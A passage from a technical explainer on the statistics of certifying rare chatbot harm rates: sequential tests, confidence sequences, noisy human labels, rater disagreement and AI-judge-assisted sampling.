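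She should set the budget with an exact binomial calculation, which any spreadsheet with a cumulative binomial function can do. At one minute per label, 31,410 labels take about 520 hours. A team that planned with Hoeffding's inequality would expect 400,000 hours and might abandon a feasible test.

Because she is guessing the true rate, she should run the calculation for several nearby rates before committing to a budget. The table gives the chance that a chatbot passes the 22-harm test on 31,410 labels.

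| True harms per 1,000 responses | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 56% |

If the harm rate could realistically be 0.6 per 1,000 and she wants a chatbot with that rate to pass 95% of the time, she needs about 53,200 labels and a cutoff of 41 harms.

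## Estimating the rate and stopping early

A certificate shows that the chatbot's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. An operator who wants to predict how many harmful responses the chatbot will give next month needs an estimate of the rate, which usually takes far more labels.

The precision of an estimate depends on how many harms the sample contains. A count of k rare harms varies by about √k by chance, so the width of the interval relative to the estimate shrinks as 1/√k, as Bai and Lam note. A 95% interval extends about 1.96/√k of the estimate in each direction, so getting within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 harms. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, finding that many takes about 96,000 labels. This is 32 times as many as the zero-harm test, whose sample would contain about three harms at that rate.

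Halving the margin to 10% requires four times as many harms, 384. The number of labels needed also rises as the chatbot gets safer. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, the 20% margin requires about 192,000 labels, while the fixed-size test can certify the same chatbot with 31,410. If the chatbot never does harm, no number of labels is enough to estimate its rate with a stated relative precision.

### Sampling until a set number of harms

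The evaluator can't choose the sample size in advance, because it depends on the rate she is trying to estimate. If she labels 96,000 responses and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, she will find about 10 harms, and her margin will be about 63% instead of 20%. Haldane (1945), in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, described the same problem for blood counts. In a count of 1,000 corpuscles, a common type might come out at 20% with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is more precise than many purposes need. A rare type might come out at 1% with a standard error of 0.31 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish it from an estimate of 2%.

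Haldane proposed fixing the number of harms, m, in advance and labelling until the evaluator has found that many. The precision is then about the same whatever the rate. If the m-th harm is found on label n, the obvious estimate m/n is slightly too high on average, because sampling always ends on a harm. In a second paper, *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), Haldane proved that (m − 1)/(n − 1) is unbiased. This formula leaves out the last label, which was certain to be a harm.

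Fixing the number of harms also makes the commonly used normal interval more reliable. In Bai and Lam's simulations, this interval contained the true rate 95.7% of the time when they sampled until the fifth event, compared with 87.0% for a fixed sample with five expected events. In *Improved Sequential Stopping Rule for Monte Carlo Simulation*, Mendo and Hernando (2008) prove that a range of relative intervals has a guaranteed confidence level under this kind of sampling, whatever the true rate.

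Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, turned the idea into a rule with a guaranteed relative error. For yes/no labels, the evaluator chooses a relative error ε and a chance of failure δ, and keeps labelling until the number of harms reaches

1 + (1 + ε) · 4(e − 2) · ln(2/δ)/ε².

She then estimates the harm rate, p, by dividing the number of harms by the number of labels. The number of labels from one harm to the next averages 1/p, and for rare harms its standard deviation is also close to 1/p. Averaging over k such gaps therefore leaves a relative error of about 1/√k, however rare the harm is.

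For an error of 20% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires 319 harms, or about 319,000 labels at a rate of 1 in 1,000. "Optimal" in the paper's title means that no rule with the same guarantee can reduce the number of labels by more than a constant factor, but that factor can be large. Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, derived a lower bound from Wald's sequential test that is only about 24,000 labels in this example.

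The rule is much stricter than it needs to be. By direct calculation, an estimate based on 319 rare harms has less than a 0.1% chance of being off by more than 20%. This also makes an objection in *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) matter less in practice. The paper claims that the proof by Dagum and colleagues has a gap that their argument can't close.

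Huber's own method removes most of the excess. After each label, the evaluator draws a random waiting time with a mean of 1 and adds it to a running total R. She stops at the k-th harm and estimates the rate as (k − 1)/R. The extra randomness makes the distribution of the relative error the same at every harm rate, so she can calculate the smallest k that works instead of relying on a loose bound. For the 20% margin, k is 97, which takes about 97,000 labels at a rate of 1 in 1,000. In Huber's comparison for a rate of 1 in 100 and a 10% margin, the new method needs 38,500 draws on average and the older rule needs 116,700. Someone who knew the rate in advance would need 37,550.

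*Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) later presented a faster two-stage version, which can reduce the number of draws by at most a fraction p, where p is the rate being estimated. That reduction is substantial for a rate of 90% but negligible for a rare harm. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) likewise lists sampling until a fixed number of events occur as a default choice for estimating the rates of rare events.

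### Wald's sequential test

An evaluator who only needs a verdict can also save labels by stopping early. The fixed-size test certifies a chatbot with at most 22 harms in 31,410 labels, so one option is to refuse the chatbot as soon as she finds the 23rd. This never changes the verdict, and it cuts the average to about 22,900 labels for a chatbot whose harm rate equals the tolerance. It saves few labels on a good chatbot, which rarely reaches 23 harms.

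Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, can stop early in either direction. The evaluator keeps a running total of the evidence for the lower rate p, here 1 in 2,000, over the tolerance q, 1 in 1,000. She starts at zero and labels responses in random order:

1. For a harmless label, she adds ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), or 0.0005004.
2. For a harmful label, she subtracts ln(q/p), or 0.693.
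3. If the total reaches ln((1 − beta)/alpha), or 2.944, she certifies the chatbot.
4. If the total falls to −ln((1 − alpha)/beta), or −2.944, she refuses it.
5. Otherwise, she labels another response.

In practice she only has to count labels and harms. If she finds no harms, she certifies after 5,885 labels, and each harm postpones certification by 1,386 labels. She refuses if five harms appear within the first 1,046 labels, and the number of harms needed for refusal rises by one with each further 1,386 labels.

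The upper boundary controls false certification because a total of 2.944 means the labels are 19 times as probable at half the tolerance as at the tolerance. The test therefore certifies a chatbot at the tolerance at most one nineteenth as often as one at half the tolerance. That works out to 5.05%, slightly over the limit, because Wald's boundaries are approximations. Raising the upper boundary to ln(1/alpha), or 2.996, guarantees at most 5% and adds about 300 labels on average for the chatbot at half the tolerance.

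For a chatbot at half the tolerance, the test uses about 17,600 labels on average. Ignoring the small amount by which the total can pass a boundary gives about 17,260, the same as the KL lower bound. Huber credits Wald with showing that no other test with the same two error probabilities has a smaller average. One harm moves the total by 0.693, so refusals usually overshoot the lower boundary, and the test wrongly refuses the better chatbot only 4% of the time instead of the permitted 5%.

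| True harms per 1,000 responses | Average labels | Chance of certification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,885 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 6,830 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 17,600 | 96% |
| 0.72 | 27,000 | 52% |
| 1 | 14,900 | 5% |

Certifying a chatbot that never does harm takes almost twice as many labels with this test as with the zero-harm test, because the evaluator designed this test for a harm rate of 1 in 2,000. But a chatbot can still pass this test after a few harms.

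The test needs the most labels on average when the true harm rate is between the two rates it compares. At about 0.72 harms per 1,000, the running total has no tendency to rise or fall, so it reaches a boundary only by chance. The average there is 27,000 labels, still below the 31,410 of the fixed-size test, but about 30% of runs take more than 31,410. Even when the harm rate is half the tolerance, about 10% of runs do. With stricter error limits, the average can also exceed the fixed size. If both error rates are 0.1%, a chatbot with a harm rate near 0.72 per 1,000 needs about 142,000 labels on average, compared with 111,700 for the fixed-size test.

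A team with a limited budget can cap the number of labels. In the simplest version, the team refuses to certify any chatbot that hasn't reached a boundary by the cap, which can only lower the chance of false certification. With a cap of 60,000 labels, fewer than 1% of runs are still undecided when the chatbot's harm rate is half the tolerance, so about 95% of such chatbots still pass. A cap of 31,410 would lower power by about ten percentage points. Ham and colleagues, whose sequential method also draws on AI judges, choose the pool of items in advance and specify a fallback test in case the pool runs out before the test reaches a decision. The evaluator has to choose the fallback before she starts, just as she does the number of harms allowed.

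### Checking an ordinary bound after every batch

Many teams label in batches and look at the results as they arrive. If they calculate the exact 95% upper bound after each batch and certify the chatbot the first time the bound falls below the tolerance, each look gives a bad chatbot another chance to pass, just as extending the sample after a harm does.

Suppose the evaluator checks after every 1,000 labels and the chatbot's harm rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. She can first certify at 3,000 labels, if the sample contains no harms, which has a probability of 5.0%. She can next certify at 5,000 labels, where the bound allows one harm, and this adds 2.0 percentage points to the probability that she certifies. Repeating the calculation for later checks gives the following totals.

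| Labels so far | Harms allowed at this check | Chance of a false certificate by now |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 9.9% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 14.5% |

By 20,000 labels, the chance is almost three times what the evaluator would report. The same problem can occur when she estimates a rate and stops once the interval looks narrow enough. Wu and Kawai warn that such rules can end sampling too soon if an early sample understates the variance, and the final interval then contains the true value less often than it should.

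If the evaluator knows how many times she will check the results, she can divide alpha among the checks. She can check 18 times between 3,000 and 20,000 labels, so each check would use an alpha of 0.28%. Certifying a chatbot with no harms would then require 5,884 labels, which rounds up to six full batches, instead of 2,995.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence lets the evaluator check the estimate as often as she likes. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance of containing the true rate only at one sample size chosen in advance. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) traces the idea to Hoeffding, Darling and Robbins, and Lai.

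One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas take this approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), and Li, Li and Dai (2023) interpret it as "wealth accumulation in a game" in *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion*. To test the tolerance q, the gambler starts with $1 and bets before each label that it will be harmless, at odds that would be fair if the harm rate were exactly q. If she stakes a share s of her money, a harmless label multiplies her money by 1 + sq/(1 − q) and a harmful one by 1 − s.

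If the true rate is q or higher, the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. The evaluator can therefore certify the chatbot as soon as the gambler reaches $20, and alpha is still at most 5%. To get a full upper bound, the evaluator runs a separate game for each possible harm rate and rules out every rate for which the gambler has reached $20.

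The two tests already described are special cases. A gambler who stakes all her money on each label loses it at the first harmful one and reaches $20 after 2,995 harmless ones, as in the zero-harm test. If she stakes half her money each time, a harmless label multiplies it by 1.0005 and a harmful one by 0.5, and Wald's test adds the logarithms of these same factors.

The best stake depends on the true rate, which the evaluator doesn't know. She can divide the $1 among many gamblers, each betting as if the true rate were a different value below the tolerance, and add up their money. The table assumes she divides the $1 evenly over all rates from 0 to 1 in 1,000. It compares how many labels this method and the ordinary exact bound need to certify. The exact bound is valid only for a single planned look.

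| Harms found | Ordinary bound, one planned look | Confidence sequence, any number of looks | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 4,510 | 51% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 6,850 | 44% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 14,080 | 34% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 21,790 | 28% |
| 20 | 29,060 | 35,800 | 23% |

For a chatbot with no harms, this takes fewer labels than dividing alpha among 18 looks, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance how many looks to take or which rate below the tolerance to design for. It can also be easy to compute. For yes/no labels, *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* describes a betting scheme that takes the same small amount of computation for each label.

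A confidence sequence doesn't guarantee a decision. If the chatbot's harm rate equals the tolerance, the gambler has at least a 95% chance of never reaching $20, so the team needs a cap on labels. When labelling stops at the cap, the latest upper bound is still valid, so the team can report it even if it is too high to certify the chatbot.

The same tool can show when an estimate is precise enough. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) explains that a confidence sequence can provide a stopping rule for reaching a chosen relative error. The evaluator keeps labelling until the upper and lower limits are close enough together, and the repeated checks don't weaken the guarantee.

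The paper also describes confidence sequences as generalisations of fixed-size inequalities such as Hoeffding's and Bernstein's, so the choice of inequality matters as much here as for a single look. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the evenly divided bets need 4,510 clean answers, while Mohandas's Hoeffding-type margin needs about 3.4 million.

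## When human labels are wrong

All the label counts so far assume that every label is correct. Real labellers miss some harmful responses and flag some harmless ones. A labeller's sensitivity, s, is the chance of flagging a harmful response, and the false-positive rate, f, is the chance of flagging a harmless one. When harm is rare, a false-positive rate of 1% undermines a test much more than a miss rate of 10%.

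Suppose labellers read 100,000 responses from a chatbot whose harm rate is 1 in 1,000. If their sensitivity is 0.9 and their false-positive rate is 0.01, they flag 90 of the 100 harmful responses and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 92% of their flags are false. OpenAI makes the same point about its search for rare mental-health conversations. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

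The zero-harm test is useless with these labellers. A chatbot that never does harm would pass a test of 2,995 labels only about once in 12 trillion attempts, because of false alarms. For it to pass 95% of the time, the labellers could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 58,000 harmless responses.

Vets face the same problem when they try to show that animals are free of a disease. *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation* describes a survey designed with a tolerance of 1 infected bird in 100, using a test with a sensitivity of 0.88 to 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0 to 1%. At the lowest sensitivity, the researchers could calculate a sample size only by assuming that the test never gave a false positive.

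### How much evidence the errors remove

If the evaluator knows both error rates, she can allow for the false alarms she expects. A chatbot with harm rate p gets flags on a share sp + f(1 − p) of its responses, so she can test the flag rate instead of the harm rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the tolerance in this way for tests that use AI judges, and the algebra is the same for people. The tolerance q becomes

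f + (s − f)q,

which is 1.089% in the example. A harmless chatbot has a flag rate of 1%.

The evaluator therefore has to distinguish 1% from 1.089%, and kl(0.01, 0.01089) is only 0.0000378. With perfect labels, the value per label for a harmless chatbot was 0.0010005, about 26 times as large. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates, always comparing a harm rate of zero with one of 1 in 1,000.

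| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Average evidence per label | Labels needed, relative to perfect labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0010005 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.0009004 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0005001 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01% | 0.000670 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.000258 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.0000465 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.0000378 | 26 |

Labellers who miss half of all harms only double the number of labels needed, while labellers who catch every harm but wrongly flag 1 in 100 harmless responses multiply it by 22. The increase for a fixed-size test is even larger than the ratio of 26 suggests, because the test can no longer require zero flagged harms. With a 5% chance of each kind of test error, it needs about 141,000 labels, compared with 2,995 for the zero-harm test with perfect labels. For a chatbot whose harm rate is half the tolerance, the fixed-size test needs about 577,000 labels,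 up from 31,410.

False alarms also change how the requirement grows. When the tolerance is well below the false-positive rate, the evidence per label is roughly

((s − f)q)² / (2f(1 − f)).

The tolerance is squared again, as in Hoeffding's inequality, but here a better formula can't remove the need for extra labels. Tightening the tolerance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes almost a hundred times as many labels, instead of ten times as many.

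### When the false-positive rate is uncertain

These figures assume that the evaluator knows the labellers' false-positive rate, f, exactly. She may know only that it is between 1% and 1.1%. If f is 1%, a chatbot whose harm rate is exactly at the tolerance gets flags on 1.089% of its responses. A chatbot that never does harm gets flags at the same rate if f is 1.089%. Any rule based on flags must therefore certify the two chatbots equally often. If it certifies the first at most 5% of the time, it also certifies the harmless one at most 5% of the time, however many labels the evaluator collects.

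The uncertainty that makes certification impossible is (s − f)q, or 0.089 percentage points here, slightly less than the tolerance. For a chatbot whose harm rate is half the tolerance, it is half as large.

If the evaluator ignores the uncertainty and assumes a single false-positive rate, a larger sample can make a wrong decision more likely. Suppose she assumes 1% and the true rate is 0.9%. A chatbot at the tolerance then gets flags on 0.989% of its responses, fewer than she expects from a harmless one, so the more labels she collects, the more likely she is to certify it. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* warns of similar errors in surveys for a tapeworm disease. Officials who assume too many false positives may declare an infected region free of the disease, while those who assume too few may fail to clear a region that is free of it.

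She could measure f by giving labellers responses already known to be harmless. If she used equal numbers of ordinary and known-harmless responses, she would need about 276,000 of each to tell a harmless chatbot from one whose harm rate is at the tolerance, even if she knew the sensitivity.

### Correcting an estimated rate

The same algebra can correct an estimate of the harm rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. If F is the observed share of flagged responses, the corrected harm rate is

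p̂ = (F − f)/(s − f).

The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms, and the denominator adjusts for misses. If s equals f, the formula fails because harmful and harmless responses are equally likely to be flagged, so flags can't be used to tell them apart.

When the evaluator has estimated s from m known harms and f from r known harmless responses, the variance of p̂ is approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + s(1 − s)p̂²/m + f(1 − f)(1 − p̂)²/r] / (s − f)².

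If she knows s and f exactly, only the first term in the brackets remains. When harm is rare, the p̂² in the second term makes uncertainty about sensitivity almost irrelevant, but uncertainty about the false-positive rate keeps nearly its full weight because (1 − p̂)² is close to 1.

Suppose labellers flag 330 of 31,410 responses. If s and f are known to be 0.9 and 0.01, the corrected estimate is 0.57 harms per 1,000, with a standard error of 0.65. Perfect labels would give a standard error of about 0.13 for a chatbot at half the tolerance. With only 300 flags, the corrected rate would be −0.5 per 1,000. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (2020) that the estimator often gives negative values. They also object to treating the error rates as known when researchers have only estimated them.

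In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

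*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* adds that Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Feng and colleagues build the same three sources of variance into a certification test. If the evaluator measured a false-positive rate of 1% on 1,000 known harmless responses, a chatbot would need a flag rate below about 0.57% to pass their test, however many other responses she labelled. A harmless chatbot would fail, because her labellers would flag about 1% of its responses.

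### Misses and planted harms

Misses don't block certification in this way, but they are harder to notice, since a labeller who never flags anything produces a clean record. If labellers raise no false alarms and have sensitivity s, a clean record bounds only the rate of harms they would have caught, so the evaluator has to divide the upper bound by s. For 3,000 clean labels and a sensitivity of 0.9, the bound rises from 0.0998% to 0.111%, which is above the tolerance. The zero-harm test then needs 3,328 labels instead of 2,995, and it needs 5,990 if the sensitivity is 0.5.

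Veterinary surveys routinely make this adjustment. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* uses a tolerance of 3.5% of herds and a test sensitivity of 80%, which gives a sample of 106 herds. A perfect test would require 85. The test's sensitivity was 83% under experimental conditions and 75% to 80% in later field trials, but a preliminary field study in Bulgaria found 59%. At 59%, the same formula gives 144 herds.

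An evaluator can measure sensitivity by planting known harms among the ordinary responses and counting how many the labellers catch. She then leaves the planted items out of the harm count. Rechecking unflagged responses would take far more work. In the running example, only about 1 unflagged response in 10,000 is a missed harm, so she would have to reread tens of thousands to find a few.

Suppose she plants 60 harms and the labellers flag 54 of them. An exact bound puts their sensitivity at 79.5% or higher, with a 2.5% chance of error. If she allows another 2.5% for the harm rate, keeping the total at 5%, she needs 4,639 clean labels. Sixty planted items are enough because she needs only a rough estimate of the sensitivity, but she has to know the false-positive rate to within a fraction of the tolerance.

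The planted harms have to be as hard to spot as real ones. If a red team writes sixty blatant examples and the chatbot's real failures are subtle errors in medical advice, the labellers' score will be too high and the evaluator will be too confident. Similarly, the animal test did better in experiments than in Bulgaria. The labellers also mustn't be able to tell which items were planted.

### Reviewing the flagged responses

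A second, more careful review of flagged responses prevents most of the damage from false alarms. It adds little work, because labellers with a 1% false-positive rate flag only about 1 response in 100. The table compares this review with adding raters to every response. Each plan has a 5% chance of certifying a chatbot whose harm rate equals the tolerance, and passes a harmless one at least 95% of the time. The error rates are again 0.9 and 0.01, and the raters' errors are independent.

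| Plan | Responses labelled | Total labels for a harmless chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per response | about 141,000 | about 141,000 |
| Three raters per response, majority decides | about 8,300 | about 24,800 |
| One rater, then a second equally good rater on flagged responses | about 6,900 | about 7,000 |
| One rater, then a panel that removes every false alarm | 3,328 | about 3,360 |

Taking the majority of three raters cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.03% and raises sensitivity to 97%, but most of the labels go to responses that nobody would have flagged. With a panel, the evaluator no longer needs to know f. The impossibility result also no longer applies, because it covers rules that use only the original flags, and the panel adds new information.

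The second review can't recover a harm that the first labeller missed, and it can wrongly reject one that the first labeller caught. If the panel confirms only 95% of the real harms it sees, the overall sensitivity falls to 0.855 and the number of responses required rises to 3,503. The evaluator should therefore run the planted harms through both stages.

Telling the first labellers to flag anything doubtful also helps. If that raises their sensitivity to 0.99 and their false-positive rate to 5%, she needs 3,025 responses and about 150 reviews, fewer labels in total than before.

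The assumption that raters err independently is optimistic. Three raters may all flag the same harmless refusal because it mentions explosives, and a majority vote then keeps the false alarm. If even 1 in 1,000 harmless responses misleads every rater this way, voting can't bring the false-positive rate below the tolerance. A panel with the written rule and time to discuss the case will probably catch more of these errors, unless it shares the raters' misunderstanding.

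Raters also carry their habits from one item to the next, so one unusually strict rater can shift the false-positive rate across a whole batch. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated how many labels it takes to show that one model is worse than another, using social media comments that the same people had labelled in batches of 20. When they kept track of which raters labelled each batch, four of the eight measures needed 2,500 labels instead of 500.

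### More raters or more responses

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied how to divide a labelling budget between more items and more raters per item. They simulated comparisons between a model that answers as the human raters do and a noisier copy of it. They varied the total budget from 100 to 50,000 labels and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, using response patterns from five sets of human labels.

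The best split between more items and more raters per item depended on the measure. For accuracy against the majority vote, one or very few raters per item usually gave the most reliable comparison. For a measure that compares the whole spread of opinion on each item, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough, but the best results came with 40 to 240 raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten.

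That advice doesn't apply to certifying a rare harm. With ten raters per item, 1,000 labels cover only 100 responses. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 is harmful, and even precise measurements of the raters' opinions about them are almost no help in estimating the rate. In the study's two datasets with only two possible labels, the rarer label was far more common, making up about a third of responses in one and about half in the other.

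The advice to use one rater for majority-vote accuracy doesn't apply here either, at least when false alarms outnumber harms. In the table above, using one rater per response takes almost six times as many labels as using three. The study gave every item the same number of raters, so its results don't cover the plan that needs the fewest labels, which uses one rater for nearly all responses and several for the few that get flagged.

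### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

All of these corrections assume that each response has a correct label. Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the rule allows both answers. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) traces disagreement about online toxicity to differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear instructions and pure chance. *DICES Dataset* (2023) collected more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations and still found a lot of disagreement. According to the paper, more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from careless rating and poor task design.

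Raters often disagree on difficult material, as the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI did. The distributions that Pandita, Korn and colleagues fitted to their data imply that two randomly chosen raters would agree on about 64% of comments in the toxicity set and 61% of items in a cross-cultural set about offensiveness. Raters probably agree much more often on ordinary chatbot traffic, but even rare disagreements can change the result.

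Suppose 1 in 500 of a chatbot's responses is a sarcastic insult, the rest are harmless, and the labelling rule doesn't mention sarcasm. The harm rate is zero if only literal insults count and 0.2% if sarcastic ones do too. Labelling more responses won't settle which figure the evaluator should compare with the tolerance.

*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proves a result of this kind for labels that a language model produces from written instructions. Suppose two readings of the instructions disagree on a share D of inputs. For example, the comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic only if sarcasm counts. Suppose also that the labels look the same whichever reading the designer intended. On each disputed input, any classifier trained on those labels is wrong under one reading or the other. Its error rates under the two readings therefore add up to at least D, so the larger is at least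 D/2, however many labels it was trained on. The same reasoning applies to harm rates. In the sarcasm example, any single estimate is off by at least 0.1 percentage points under one of the two readings, which is the whole tolerance.

Anahtarci cautions that extending the guarantee to human interpretations requires outside validation. Human labellers can also ask what the rule was meant to cover, which the proof doesn't allow. But the basic argument needs only that the labels don't reveal the intended reading, and that can happen with people too. Rewording the instructions can also change the result, as in a test on a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, where one prompt produced certified ambiguity and a paraphrase produced none.

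The evaluator has to settle disputed cases by changing the labeling rule, ideally after a small pilot and before collecting the labels used for the certificate. If nobody can agree on a rule, she can count a response as harmful if it is harmful under at least one reasonable reading. A certificate issued this way holds under every reasonable reading, but a chatbot with many disputed responses will fail.

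She could instead accept the disagreement and define the harm rate as the chance that a randomly chosen rater would call a random response harmful. One randomly chosen rater per response is then enough, and the earlier formulas apply without correction for error, because each rater's honest opinion is correct by definition. But this changes what the tolerance means, since a rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that all raters call 1 response in 1,000 harmful, or that a tenth of raters call 1 in 100 harmful. To tell these apart, she would need many raters on the same responses, and there the advice from Google and Rochester does apply.

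## Using AI judges to reduce human labelling

Once the evaluator has a clear labelling rule, she can have an AI judge apply it to every response before anyone reads one. She may then need fewer human labels than the KL bound of 17,260 in the running example. That bound assumes she knows nothing about a response until a person labels it, but the judge's verdict already gives her some evidence about what the human label will be.

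Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, and she knows both exactly. Then 4.3% of the flagged responses are harmful if the chatbot's harm rate is 1 in 2,000, and 8.3% are harmful if the rate equals the tolerance of 1 in 1,000. Distinguishing 4.3% from 8.3% is much easier than distinguishing 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 1,000, so a human label on a flagged response provides about 80 times as much evidence as one on a random response. A label on an unflagged response provides only about a tenth as much evidence as one on a random response.

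### Labelling risky responses more often

The simplest way to use such a clue is to label more of the responses that look risky and then correct for having done so. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that does this every day at Pinterest. It estimates prevalence, the share of all views that went to content violating a policy:

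1. A safety model gives each item a risk score, and the system multiplies the score by the item's number of views to get a weight. A small constant keeps every weight above zero, so that any item can enter the sample.
2. The system draws items with probability proportional to their weights and labels them.
3. It divides each drawn item's views by that item's chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much.

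If item i has C_i views, label Y_i (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) and selection probability p_i, the estimate is

Σ(C_i · Y_i/p_i) / Σ(C_i/p_i).

The risk score affects which items get labels but not what the estimate converges to. A bad score makes the interval wider instead of biasing the estimate.

Adding the risk scores to sampling by views multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The number of labels needed usually falls by a somewhat smaller factor, because uneven weights add variance. In the paper's simulation, 0.5% of items are violations, and scores average 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for everything else. Those settings imply about 3.9 times as many violations in the sample, but reduce the labels needed for the same precision by a factor of only about 3.6.

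At Pinterest, a language model produces the labels. People check a random subsample and a reference set that policy experts have labelled. The reweighting therefore gives the share of views that this model would label as violating, which can differ from the share that a person would. Dobi and colleagues give the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, but in production they prefer to monitor the labeller's error rates. They also report that unclear cases and changes in the mix of topics, which more labels can't fix, often move the daily figure more than sampling error does.

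Daily intervals are still wide when violations are very rare, because a single violation with a low risk score can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a judge flags 10,000 of a chatbot's million responses, and people label 5,000 of the flagged responses and 5,000 of the others. Each harmful response they find in the flagged group represents 2 responses in that group, and each one they find among the others represents 198. If they find 400 harmful responses in the flagged group and none among the others, the estimate is 0.8 per 1,000. Finding one among the others would raise it to almost 1 per 1,000.

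### Correcting the judge with a random human sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Ham and colleagues credit to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), uses the judge's labels directly. The judge labels a very large number of responses, and people label a small random sample of them. The evaluator takes the judge's overall flag rate and adds the human flag rate minus the judge's flag rate in the sample. If the judge flags 1.089% of all responses and overstates the harm rate by 0.989 percentage points in the sample, the estimate is 0.1%.

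The correction removes the judge's bias but adds its random errors. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and the judge's false-positive rate is 1%, the difference between the judge's label and the human label has about ten times the variance of the human label alone. Estimating the harm rate to within 20% would then take about 960,000 human labels, compared with 96,000 without the judge.

She can avoid this loss by giving the judge less weight. If she multiplies its labels by 0.08 in both parts of the formula, the requirement falls to about 88,900, which is 7% below the requirement without a judge. In general, the best weight saves a fraction of the human labels equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For rare harms, this is approximately

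sensitivity × the share of flags that are correct.

In the example, that is 0.9 × 0.083, or about 7%. If at least half of the judge's flags are false alarms, the saving can't exceed one half. An accurate judge can easily have this many false alarms, because at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces more false alarms than correct flags. Dorner and colleagues (2025) also study how many human labels a judge can save. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, classify that work as research on the precision and cost of estimates.

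The limit of one half applies when the responses people label are chosen at random. They can save much more by labelling a larger share of the flagged responses than of the unflagged ones. The table gives the number of human labels needed to estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20%, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9. The last column is for the most efficient split of labels between flagged and unflagged responses.

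| Judge's false-positive rate | Prediction-powered, unweighted | Prediction-powered, best weight | More labels on flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 960,000 | 88,900 | 16,100 |
| 0.1% | 105,500 | 55,100 | 11,500 |
| 0.01% | 19,200 | 18,200 | 10,200 |

Even the worst judge in the table cuts the requirement in the last column from 96,000 labels to 16,100. But about 12,400 of those labels go to unflagged responses, where people would find only one or two missed harms. The usual normal-approximation interval is unreliable with so few harms, so the 20% margin is approximate.

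An evaluator can also use prior knowledge of the judge's accuracy. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* combines a small set of human labels, a large set of judge labels and known limits on the judge's error rates. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable, and this method considers only values that respect the limits. In the paper's experiments, the estimates were more accurate and less variable than those from prediction-powered inference.

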